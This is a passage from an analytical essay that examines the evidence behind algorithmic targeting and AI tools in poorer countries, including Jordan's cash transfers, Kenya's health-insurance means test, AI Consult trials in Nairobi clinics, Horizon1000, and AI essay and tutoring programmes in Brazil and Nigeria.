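Under the formula, 80 per cent of the money goes to poor households, compared with 30 per cent under the lottery. The formula also leaves out 180 of the 300 poor households, or 60 per cent. The budget is too small to reach 150 of these even with perfect knowledge of who is poor, and the formula's mistakes account for the other 30.

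The World Bank defends Takaful by citing who receives the money, while Human Rights Watch cites the people left out and points to an International Labour Organization finding that Jordan's aid schemes reached less than a third of the officially poor. Both claims can be true. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues reported both that their method improved on others and that it still missed 53 per cent of poor people.

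The underlying disagreement is about the budget. If it is fixed, an equal share for everyone is tiny, and in the simulations for Togo every targeting method did more good than equal shares when the researchers set the number and size of payments well. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to spend more and pay benefits for all children, old people and people with disabilities. A consultancy estimated that this would cost just under 1 per cent of national income in the first year and slightly over 2 per cent by 2035, compared with 0.7 per cent for the National Aid Fund's whole budget in 2023. Paying everyone in a category would remove the need to guess incomes, but poor adults outside those categories would still get nothing.

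The public cannot tell from either argument how many poor families in Jordan went without aid because of the formula and how many because of the budget. They would need the formula's error rates, which Human Rights Watch asked the government to publish. In October 2024 the World Bank (2024) called the programme "a shining example" and said that digitisation had minimised errors, but it was referring to how people receive payments, not how the agency selects them.

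The agency later became somewhat more open. It worked with Janz and Nimeh, who published the full formula and studied the effects of the money from 2022 to 2024, mainly by comparing households just below the income limit with households just above it. Families who got the money were 37 percentage points more likely to have all their children enrolled in school, or about 19 points by a second method. Their household heads were also more likely to work. But recipients reported lower incomes, not counting the transfer, and owned fewer assets than families who did not get the money.

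These results are shaky. Data corrections removed many households close to the limit, school records may have been checked more thoroughly for recipients, and people have a reason to understate their income to the agency that pays them. The registry also has no data on consumption, which Jordan uses to measure poverty. The programme had grown to more than 170,000 households long before the study appeared in December 2025. The government had a better justification for this than the buyers of One Laptop per Child did, because many earlier studies had found that cash transfers help poor families, but there was much less evidence for its method of selecting recipients.

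### Kenya's means test for health insurance

Kenya has used the same kind of formula since October 2024 to decide what people must pay for public health insurance. A mistake can therefore add to a family's bills, whereas in Jordan it deprives a family of a payment. President William Ruto promised in 2023 that "no Kenyan will be left behind" by the new scheme, which the Social Health Authority runs. Informal workers could previously join for a flat 500 shillings a month. They must now pay 2.75 per cent of their income, which the authority estimates from 43 variables, such as the type of roof and whether the household owns a radio.

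The newsrooms Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian investigated the formula for more than ten months. The authority ignored a request for details until the ombudsman ordered it to respond, and then supplied the variables and the method but not the weights. The journalists rebuilt the model from the government survey the authority had used, setting aside a fifth of the households for testing. Their version overestimated the means of 80 per cent of the poorest households and underestimated those of more than 60 per cent of the richest. Of the households in the poorest two-fifths, it placed 39 per cent above that group.

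This pattern follows from the mathematics. A regression gives each household roughly the average for households that look like it, so its estimates bunch towards the middle. How much they bunch depends on R², the share of the variation that the model explains:

average estimated distance from the middle = R² × true distance from the middle

Kenya's model had an R² of 0.46 for rural households. Because the model works with logarithms, a rural household that consumes half the typical amount will on average get an estimate of about 73 per cent of the typical amount (0.5^0.46). It would then owe about 45 per cent too much. A household that consumes twice the typical amount would owe about 31 per cent too little.

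In Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early version of the system, says the government chose to assess richer people correctly even though this meant overcharging more of the poor. He reasoned that a rich person who is undercharged will keep quiet, while a poor person who is overcharged will appeal. This depends on appeals correcting overcharges, but Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while she was pregnant, had her appeal rejected without a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports (2026).

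Kenya's government launched the system even though the consultancy IDinsight had told it days earlier that the system was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and relied on outdated data. IDinsight's proposed changes improved predictions for poor households by only 7 per cent in its own tests and made matters worse in the journalists' tests. Sources told Africa Uncensored that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had also warned about the formula before the launch.

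The promise to the poor may have made this easier, but insiders gave other reasons. One said Ruto wanted the reform finished in months when it needed years, and an engineer recalled the government asking whether the formula could have "a higher yield". Kenya's hurry was political, while Togo faced a real emergency and still collected new survey data before using phone records to choose recipients. The researchers also published the method's error rates.

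The Social Health Authority defended the formula as fair to poor households. According to the authority's figures in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026), 45 per cent of assessed informal households owe 300 to 500 shillings a month, and another 47 per cent owe 501 to 850. These figures don't establish whether the charges are right. A bill of 850 shillings implies an income of about 31,000 shillings a month, and the authority did not say how many of the households billed that amount earn that much.

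More than half of the assessed households owe more than the old flat fee, but 45 per cent owe the same or less. The old fee charged a street hawker as much as a prosperous trader. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it did not compare the means test with other ways of setting premiums, and that its reconstruction may differ from the model in use. Its findings are strong evidence that the formula overcharges many poor people, but they do not show that the poor as a group were better off before.

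In July 2026 Ruto announced plans to drop a different means test, for university funding, and a senator urged him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance (allAfrica, *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn*, 2026). Ruto instead told parliament in November that 33.7 million people had registered, up from about 8 million under the old scheme in 2022, and presented this as evidence that families were better protected from medical bills (allAfrica, *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?*, 2026). Registration is a poor measure of protection, because hospitals can turn away people who have registered but not paid, or charge them for treatment. In August, when 32.2 million had registered, only 5 million were paying premiums (Kahenda, *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*).

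## AI for clinics without doctors: tuberculosis X-rays and AI Consult in Kenya

Togo, Jordan and Kenya used algorithms to distribute money. In health care, trained staff are often scarce, and AI is meant to provide some of their judgement. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis takes the place of a radiologist. AI Consult, used in a network of clinics in Nairobi, checks the work of clinical officers, who see patients on their own after a three-year diploma. The main argument for both is the shortage of doctors. WHO recommended the X-ray software after independent tests of its accuracy. AI Consult was tested in a randomised trial that measured patients' health, which is rarer, but a $50 million plan to bring AI to African clinics began before the results came out.

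### How WHO judged software that reads X-rays

The software gives each X-ray a score for signs of tuberculosis. A health programme chooses a cut-off, and anyone whose X-ray scores above it goes on to a laboratory test. With a lower cut-off, the programme finds more patients but also sends more healthy people for testing.

Before WHO made its recommendation in 2021, independent evaluators ran the products on stored X-rays of people who had also had a laboratory test, so they could compare both the software and human readers with the laboratory result. Using images outside the manufacturers' control helps prevent the error made in Salta, where near-copies of the training records ended up in the test data. WHO's 2014 target for any quick first test for tuberculosis was to detect at least 90 per cent of people who have the disease (sensitivity) and clear at least 70 per cent of people who don't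 (specificity). WHO also advises programmes to check the software's cut-off on their own population before relying on it.

*Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared five products on X-rays of 23,954 people from three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the Bangladeshi radiologists. With the cut-off set to catch 90 per cent of cases, only two products also met the target of clearing 70 per cent of people without the disease. qXR cleared 74 per cent and its rival CAD4TB 73 per cent. Any of the five could have halved the number of laboratory tests while catching more than 90 per cent of cases. All were less accurate for people over 60 and for people who had had tuberculosis before.

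The same accuracy has very different consequences depending on how common the disease is. The table applies qXR's results from Dhaka to two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people.

| | Clinic where 150 people have tuberculosis | Village where 10 people have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease flagged | 135 | 9 |
| People with the disease missed | 15 | 1 |
| Healthy people flagged | 221 | 257 |
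| Share of flagged people who have the disease | 38% | 3% |

In the village, 97 per cent of the people flagged are healthy, so the laboratory test is essential. A programme that treated people based on the X-ray alone would do a lot of harm.

None of this is evidence about patient outcomes, but accuracy is a better guide to benefit here than for most medical AI, because doctors already know how to cure tuberculosis. A person whom the software finds will probably benefit if they get the laboratory test and the drugs, but those later steps can fail. In the English lung cancer trial, qXR sped up reports but not diagnosis, because the delay was elsewhere in the process. A tuberculosis programme can check for this fairly cheaply by counting how many flagged people start treatment.

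The software is now in wide use. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* reports that a South African programme had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics, according to figures presented in December 2024. It adds that mining communities in Zimbabwe use similar technology to look for silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, which WHO's recommendation does not cover. The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has put $170 million into AI-based tuberculosis screening over four years. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the fund's head, Peter Sands, called the impact "very significant" at the World Economic Forum in Davos, giving the example of screening in refugee camps in Chad, where there were no radiologists. The spending and coverage figures do not show how many more people were cured.

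### AI Consult and the study of July 2025

AI Consult is much harder to evaluate than tuberculosis software because it comments on almost any illness that a patient brings to a clinic, while tuberculosis software only checks X-rays for signs of one disease. Penda Health, the social enterprise that built AI Consult, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods.

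Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and many did not bother. The second version, from January 2025, works in the background:

1. The clinician types something into the patient's electronic record, such as symptoms, a diagnosis or a prescription, and moves to the next field.
2. The system sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, along with instructions that summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines.
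3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green means no concern. Yellow is a warning that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician decides what to do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this version that covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. At each clinic, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians got the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the notes from clinicians with the tool.

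Ten of the 18 people who wrote the study worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. Both organisations had an interest in a good result. That doesn't make the result wrong, and random assignment and blind rating help protect against bias.

The percentages are relative, and the paper's other figures show what they mean in practice. Clinicians would have to see 13.9 patients with the tool to avoid one treatment error, and 18.1 to avoid one diagnostic error. The error rate without the tool follows from these numbers:

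error rate = 1 ÷ (patients per error avoided × relative reduction)

For treatment errors, this gives 1 ÷ (13.9 × 0.127), or about 57 per cent of visits without the tool, compared with about 49 per cent with it. Diagnostic errors fell from about 35 per cent to 29 per cent. Yet when Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, only 4.3 per cent of those treated without the tool said they were not feeling better. Most of what the physicians counted as errors therefore did not leave patients feeling ill a week later. Some errors may have caused harm that took longer to appear, and others may have been gaps in the notes rather than in the care.

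With the tool, 3.8 per cent of patients were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Korom and colleagues report this in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, where they project that the tool would avert treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. The telephone survey was also a weak test, because Penda reached fewer than 40 per cent of patients and patients' own opinions can mislead. For example, patients given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones.

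Two more results matter for anyone who wants to copy the programme. Treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent in the first month, which could have been chance. The larger effect came after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they ignored red alerts compared with their colleagues. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it, and a busy clinic may not have three extra minutes per patient.

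Robert Korom, who leads Penda's clinical work and co-wrote the study, told TIME that the findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda". He based that view on better notes, before anyone had shown that patients were healthier.

### Horizon1000 and the argument for speed

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000 in January 2026. It starts in Rwanda, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow. Its budget of up to $50 million includes technology and technical support as well as money, and works out to at most $50,000 for each of the 1,000 clinics.

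In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, Gates (2026) appealed directly to equity, writing that people in poorer places "shouldn't have to wait decades for new technologies to reach them". Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers, and poor-quality care contributes to between 6 and 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. "Today's AI can help save those lives", he wrote. The shortage and the deaths are well documented, but the claim that AI can prevent those deaths needs outcome evidence, and Gates cites none in the version of the essay that KT Press published in Rwanda.

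At Davos, Gates and Sands presented fast adoption of AI in poorer countries as an advantage. Gates expected quicker progress there because "the need is so great" and governments were keen. According to Cullinan, Sands thought lighter regulation and fewer jobs at risk would help. Sands also warned that many clinics lack internet or electricity, and that some people were promoting AI tools without a clear problem to solve.

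Horizon1000 is broader than AI Consult. GeekWire lists patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals among Horizon1000's uses. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) reports that Gates also wants to give patients a free AI adviser in their own language that they can use at home. A tool that fills in forms needs much less evidence than one that advises a sick person at home, where no clinician can catch a mistake. The studies of AI Consult provide little evidence about home use, because a clinical officer always made the final decision.

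In its launch announcement, *Horizon 1000* (2026), OpenAI calls the plan a pilot and promises to measure success "by what meaningfully improves care for patients and the health workforce". The announcement does not name a comparison group or a health outcome, so readers cannot tell what result would count as failure. A more detailed plan may exist elsewhere.

In March 2026, two months after the launch, a review of the first version of AI Consult found more risk than Penda's own audit had. Penda's quality team had checked 100 randomly chosen responses and found none unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In 115 of them (7.8 per cent), the AI gave advice that could have caused harm, most often by suggesting an unsuitable drug. If that were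 the true rate, an audit of 100 responses would find no harmful advice only about three times in 10,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

In 67 of the 115 visits, some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes, although follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. The physicians also had safety concerns about 37 per cent of the notes that clinicians wrote before asking the AI. In 118 visits, the AI's advice helped to reduce a risk.

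That month Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned against "a premature celebration" of AI in African health care. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu (2026) contrasted two studies of AI Consult that had different results. He still thought AI could help if health services introduced it with care.

### What the randomised trial measured

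The trial results appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored the trial, and the Gates Foundation paid for it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial worked.

A trial randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics access to AI Consult, while the other 51 worked without it. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. Kenyan family physicians then decided whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure. A treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency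 or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients.

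The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The interval makes a halving unlikely. In absolute terms, the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw numbers lean slightly against the tool. They give an odds ratio of

(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) ≈ 1.08

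while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 leans in its favour. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, but their table of patients suggests a reason. The researchers randomised clinicians, and the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group. At Pipeline it was 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24.

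An uneven spread like this can reverse a result if some clinics have sicker patients than others. In an invented example with two clinics, the tool prevents a quarter of failures at each:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 36 of 1,200 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 12 of 1,200 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 39 of 1,600 (2.4%) | 28 of 1,600 (1.75%) |

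The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of its patients went to the clinic where more people fail to recover, with or without the tool. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this problem, and the adjustment does roughly that. It also accounts for differences between individual clinicians.

Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation. The support is weaker than that count suggests, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted figure is still the better guide, but its exact value is uncertain because the model behind it was fitted to only 196 treatment failures.

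Coverage of the trial could leave readers with opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, which were slightly worse for patients in the AI group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives the adjusted figure, a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures. Both state that the difference was not statistically significant.

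### Better notes, uncertain benefits and a low price

The clearest improvement was in the notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. Agweyu and colleagues consider this strong evidence of both better care and better record-keeping.

Their other results make the claim about care less certain. Clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so better plans in the record may partly reflect the AI's writing. The researchers found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how clinicians diagnosed and treated high blood pressure and malnutrition. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

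The effect may have been modest partly because clinicians often did not follow good advice. The physicians examined 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and considered 92 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these visits and partly in 57 per cent. In 72 per cent, the physicians thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Penda's coaching had reduced this problem in the earlier study, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool. A government that provides the tool without coaching would probably get results closer to the trial's.

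The comparison clinicians had also had some contact with AI. Staff at all 16 clinics could use the first version in 2024, and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who used the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before it warned them. If some of those clinicians joined the comparison group, the trial would underestimate AI Consult's effect on people who have never used it.

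The researchers found 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across the trial and attributed none to the tool. Of the 1,000 serious warnings, 42 contained advice that the physicians rated as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, as the researchers acknowledge in the discussion, although they call the tool "safe" in the abstract. A trial of this size would have almost no chance of detecting one extra death per 10,000 patients.

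The AI model cost $0.04 per patient. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, the researchers' central estimate, the model would cost about $8 per failure avoided. Antibiotic spending was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. At such prices, even a small benefit would be worth having. But the $0.04 excludes the electronic record system, computers, internet access, coaching and staff time, which are likely to cost the most in clinics that still use paper.

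The trial's results may also not apply to Horizon1000, because Penda is a private, urban network with electronic records and regular quality checks. AI might do more good in a rural public clinic where care starts out worse, or less good if the internet connection keeps failing.

### What the funders could have known

The dates support only part of the story critics could easily tell, that funders expanded AI in clinics after learning that it did not help patients.

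| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | PATH announces the trial |
| 16 July 2025 | Enrolment ends |
| July 2025 | Penda and OpenAI publish their own study |
| 16 December 2025 | *Nature Medicine* receives the trial manuscript |
| January 2026 | The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announce Horizon1000 |
| 2 June 2026 | *Nature Medicine* accepts the manuscript |
| 26 June 2026 | The results appear |

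PATH (2025) had said it expected results by the end of that year, so anyone planning Horizon1000 could have known they were close. By January 2026 the researchers had finished the analysis and sent it to a journal. The team had some figures much earlier. PATH had hired two outside academics to work out how large an extended trial would need to be, and their calculations, dated 25 July 2025, used "initial results". Those figures may have shown only how rare bad outcomes were in the two groups combined, not whether the tool worked.

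The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. Agweyu and colleagues state that neither organisation had a role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, but they do not report when either learned the result. There is therefore no public evidence that the funders launched Horizon1000 knowing that the trial had found no significant benefit.

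Horizon1000's backers knew, or could have known, the results of the July 2025 study, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. It found fewer errors in clinicians' notes but no significant improvement in how patients felt. Horizon1000 therefore shows the first sign of a lowered bar, because the decision to expand came before the outcome evidence. Waiting for journal publication would have delayed the announcement by about five months, which might have harmed patients.

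There are good reasons not to read too much into this. A trial of one tool in one city could not have settled whether a programme with several uses in four countries should go ahead. The funders called the programme a pilot, and Rwanda's government wanted it. Five weeks passed between the submission and the launch, which is very little time to rethink an international programme.

The comparison with richer countries doesn't clearly show a double standard either. Gates observes that patients there may already have seen a doctor who uses AI to take notes, and hardly any of the AI devices that American regulators have authorised have been tested in trials of patient outcomes. AI Consult, built for people with modest incomes in Nairobi, has had a harder test than almost all of those devices, and the foundation that wanted AI in more clinics paid for that test. This fits the opposite hypothesis,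 that vulnerable users attract more scrutiny.

Official checks were less consistent. An ethics committee, two county governments and Kenya's national science commission approved the trial, and an independent board monitored safety. But the medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. If Penda had deployed the tool without a trial, the regulator would apparently have had no authority over it. The same gap would exist for a tool serving wealthy private patients, so it does not depend on an appeal to equity.

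Journalists also asked sensible questions, even at two outlets that disclose that the Gates Foundation funds some of their work. Adegoke wrote at the launch that nobody had yet tested whether AI could make up for cuts in aid, and raised the problem of maintenance costs once the first funding ends. NPR asked in the headline of its report on the trial whether patients had benefited.

### What supporters said after the trial

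The researchers were open about the disappointing result. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a senior author of the trial, called it "reassuring but also sobering". But he told NPR that he was working to introduce the tool around the world. He expects it to have an "important incremental effect", and says treatment failures are too rare in primary care for a trial of this size to detect such an effect.

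He may have in mind cases like that of a four-month-old boy who was brought to one of the clinics with a fever and a blocked nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought the boy had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, two telephone calls within a fortnight might not have revealed the mistake, so the trial's results could leave out a real benefit of this kind. But harmful advice could also have effects that take longer than a fortnight to appear, and one success cannot show whether such benefits are more common than such harms.

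Mateen says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A rough calculation suggests that a smaller one could answer the main question. For the usual standards of proof, the number of patients needed in each group is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. To confirm the effect that the trial estimated, a fall from 2 per cent to about 1.55 per cent, this gives roughly 13,300. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, and the researchers allowed for this by multiplying by 1.5. That makes about 20,000 per group, or 40,000 in all. The figure of 139,000 probably refers to hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still, since Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in these would take more than 100,000 patients.

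Bill Gates spoke in Rwanda on 22 July 2026, less than a month after the trial results appeared. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports him saying that if AI went to rich countries first, it "would be a great injustice", and that tools to help health workers make decisions "will save many, many lives". His foundation had just tested a tool of this kind without finding a significant benefit. The report does not mention the trial, so it is unclear whether he was dismissing the result or wasn't asked about it. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September the foundation pledged at least $1 billion for AI over two years.

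The researchers considered enrolling more patients but decided that it would take too much money and organisation. Horizon1000 could make a larger trial much easier if its funders and governments drew lots to decide which clinics start first, as Andhra Pradesh did with its smartcards. Even 139,000 patients would be only 139 from each of 1,000 clinics, though randomising whole clinics would raise the number needed somewhat. The main extra cost would be following up the patients.

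## AI in schools: Brazil, Nigeria and Los Angeles

School systems also turn to AI to give disadvantaged pupils help that richer families can buy, such as detailed comments on an essay or an hour with a tutor. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo ran a large randomised trial of essay-marking software before buying the software for every final-year pupil. In Edo State, Nigeria, the World Bank tested after-school tutoring with a chatbot on a small scale, then made the result sound much bigger than it was. Los Angeles launched a chatbot without first finding out whether it helped pupils learn, and switched it off a few months later when the company behind it collapsed.

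### How Espírito Santo tested its essay software

Brazil's national secondary school exam, the ENEM, largely determines who can go to university. Private school pupils outscore public school pupils in every part, by 13 to 21 per cent in the multiple-choice papers and by 43 per cent in the essay. Public school teachers often have too little time to comment on practice essays. Letrus, a Brazilian company, sells software that does part of this work.

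Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, report a trial of two versions of Letrus during the 2019 school year:

1. In both versions, pupils wrote five practice essays on an online platform over the year.
2. As soon as a pupil submitted an essay, the software pointed out features such as spelling mistakes and informal language, and placed the essay on a bar with five levels.
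3. In the AI-only version, the pupil also got a predicted exam score straight away, with comments from a database that matched the score for each skill.
4. In the other version, Letrus withheld the predicted score, and a person marked the essay about three days later for a fee of 3.50 reais ($0.85).

The researchers assigned 178 public schools, with about 19,000 pupils, by lottery. Fifty-five schools got the AI-only version, 55 got the version with human markers, and 68 continued without either. Letrus could supply human markers to at most 55 schools that year, so most schools would have gone without them anyway. The state had also sent 8,000 laptops to schools in all three groups, so extra computers cannot explain a difference in scores.

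The researchers filed a pre-analysis plan, a document that commits them to particular outcomes and calculations before they see the results. The trial's registration, *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve Writing?* (Riva, Ferman and Lima, 2018), already listed the ENEM essay score as the main outcome. Such a plan stops researchers from testing many outcomes and presenting a chance result as the finding. If a tool does nothing and they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they should expect one to look significant by chance.

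The researchers also had a second essay to study. The state added it to its own exam, in the same format as the ENEM, partly because the researchers feared that the government might not release the ENEM data. The last practice essay on Letrus was about art and culture, and the ENEM then happened to ask about access to cinema, so pupils who had used the software might simply have been lucky with the topic. But the state's essay was about the Portuguese language, and the results were similar.

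### What a gain of 0.095 standard deviations means

Both versions of Letrus raised essay scores by 0.095 standard deviations (0.094 in a later version of the paper). Researchers use this unit to compare tests with different scales:

effect in standard deviations = difference between the groups' average scores ÷ spread of pupils' scores

J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students’ writing skills* reports a gain of 17 points out of 1,000. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a middle-ranked pupil ahead of about 4 more pupils in every 100. The software closed about 9 per cent of the gap between public and private schools.

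That is a small change for any one pupil, but few programmes for pupils of this age do better, and the researchers' benchmark for final-year programmes is a median effect of about 0.05. Pupils with Letrus wrote about six and a half practice essays in the year instead of five, and discussed about 35 per cent more graded essays with their teachers. The largest gains, of 0.14 to 0.16, were in proposing a solution to a social problem, which the researchers consider the most sophisticated skill in the exam. They had expected software to be weak at judging this skill, and they think teachers made up for what the AI could not do. Scores in other subjects did not change.

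In 2022 the state's education department announced that it would provide Letrus to all final-year pupils in its public schools, citing the effect on test scores. It bought the AI-only version because human markers had added nothing measurable to scores in the trial. Human marking for 28,000 pupils writing five essays each would have cost up to $119,000 a year at the 2019 fee.

Letrus had an obvious equity appeal, but the state still asked for proof. J-PAL reports that the chance of a rigorous test helped convince the government to run the pilot, since officials wanted to spend limited public money on something that worked. UNESCO, by contrast, announced a prize for Letrus in May 2020, six months before the researchers finished their first draft.

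### Where the Brazilian evidence runs out

The state chose the 178 schools partly by how ready for online technology they had seemed in a 2017 survey. As a result, 93 per cent of them had broadband, compared with 80 per cent of schools across the state. Only one was rural, although about 7 per cent of the state's schools are. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about the pupils who are hardest to reach, but the sample did include about 84 per cent of pupils in the state's urban public schools.

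Pupils have also used the software less since the trial. In 2019, between 75 and 80 per cent of pupils in the Letrus schools submitted each essay. Across the state, the average submission rate was 50 per cent in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2023. Nobody has measured the effect in those years, but if the benefit is proportional to use, the average effect would have fallen to about 0.06 in 2022 and 0.07 in 2023.

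The public claims have become bolder. A later J-PAL brief says that after adopting the tool, Espírito Santo "jumped from 11th to 1st place in national writing rankings". This is only a before-and-after comparison, the kind of evidence J-PAL runs trials to replace. Rankings also exaggerate small differences. According to a profile of Letrus published by ENETOSH, a European education network, pupils with the software would have ranked second in the country and the comparison group eighth. If a gap of 17 points out of 1,000 separates second place from eighth, the states' scores must be very close together.

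Letrus now reaches more than a million pupils across Brazil, and the company shows other state governments the results from Espírito Santo. A second randomised trial was going to follow 100,000 pupils in Ceará state to see whether more of them went to university or found work, but it ended when its funder, USAID, closed in 2025. So even the best-tested of these programmes has expanded well beyond its evidence.

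### Six weeks of tutoring in Edo State

The World Bank ran its Nigerian trial in nine public schools in Benin City, the capital of Edo State, in June and July 2024. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English programme for pupils of about 15. The programme used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. About half of the eligible pupils signed up. Places were offered by lottery to 657 of them, and 671 did not get one.

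The programme had twelve sessions of 90 minutes. Pupils sat in pairs at a computer, in groups of about 30. A teacher gave them a first prompt written to make the chatbot act as a tutor instead of handing out answers, then walked around to keep them on task. Power cuts and lost internet connections were common. Attendance averaged 72 per cent, or about 13 hours per pupil.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
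|---|---|
| Final test, all questions | 0.31 |
| English questions | 0.24 |
| Questions about AI | 0.31 |
| Questions about digital skills | 0.14 |
| School's own end-of-year English exam | 0.21 |

The gain on the school's exam is the most impressive of these. That exam covered the whole year's work, so the programme seems to have done more than prepare pupils for its own test. The result on questions about AI is less surprising, since only one group had spent six weeks using it.

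In Edo, one group got up to 18 extra hours of English with a supervising teacher, a computer, a partner and a chatbot, while the comparison group got only their normal lessons. The trial therefore measures the effect of all these additions together, whereas in Brazil all the schools had laptops and only some had the software. In a later World Bank blog post, *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, staff who worked on the Edo study acknowledge that they "cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone". They think it played a central part, because tutoring by a person in groups that large usually achieves little. That argument is reasonable, but a third group with the same hours and teachers and no chatbot would have tested it. De Simone and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for future research.

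A more serious weakness is that many pupils missed the final test. Of those offered a place, 422 (64 per cent) took the test, compared with 337 (50 per cent) in the comparison group. The lottery made the two groups alike at the start, but the pupils who took the test may have differed between the groups.

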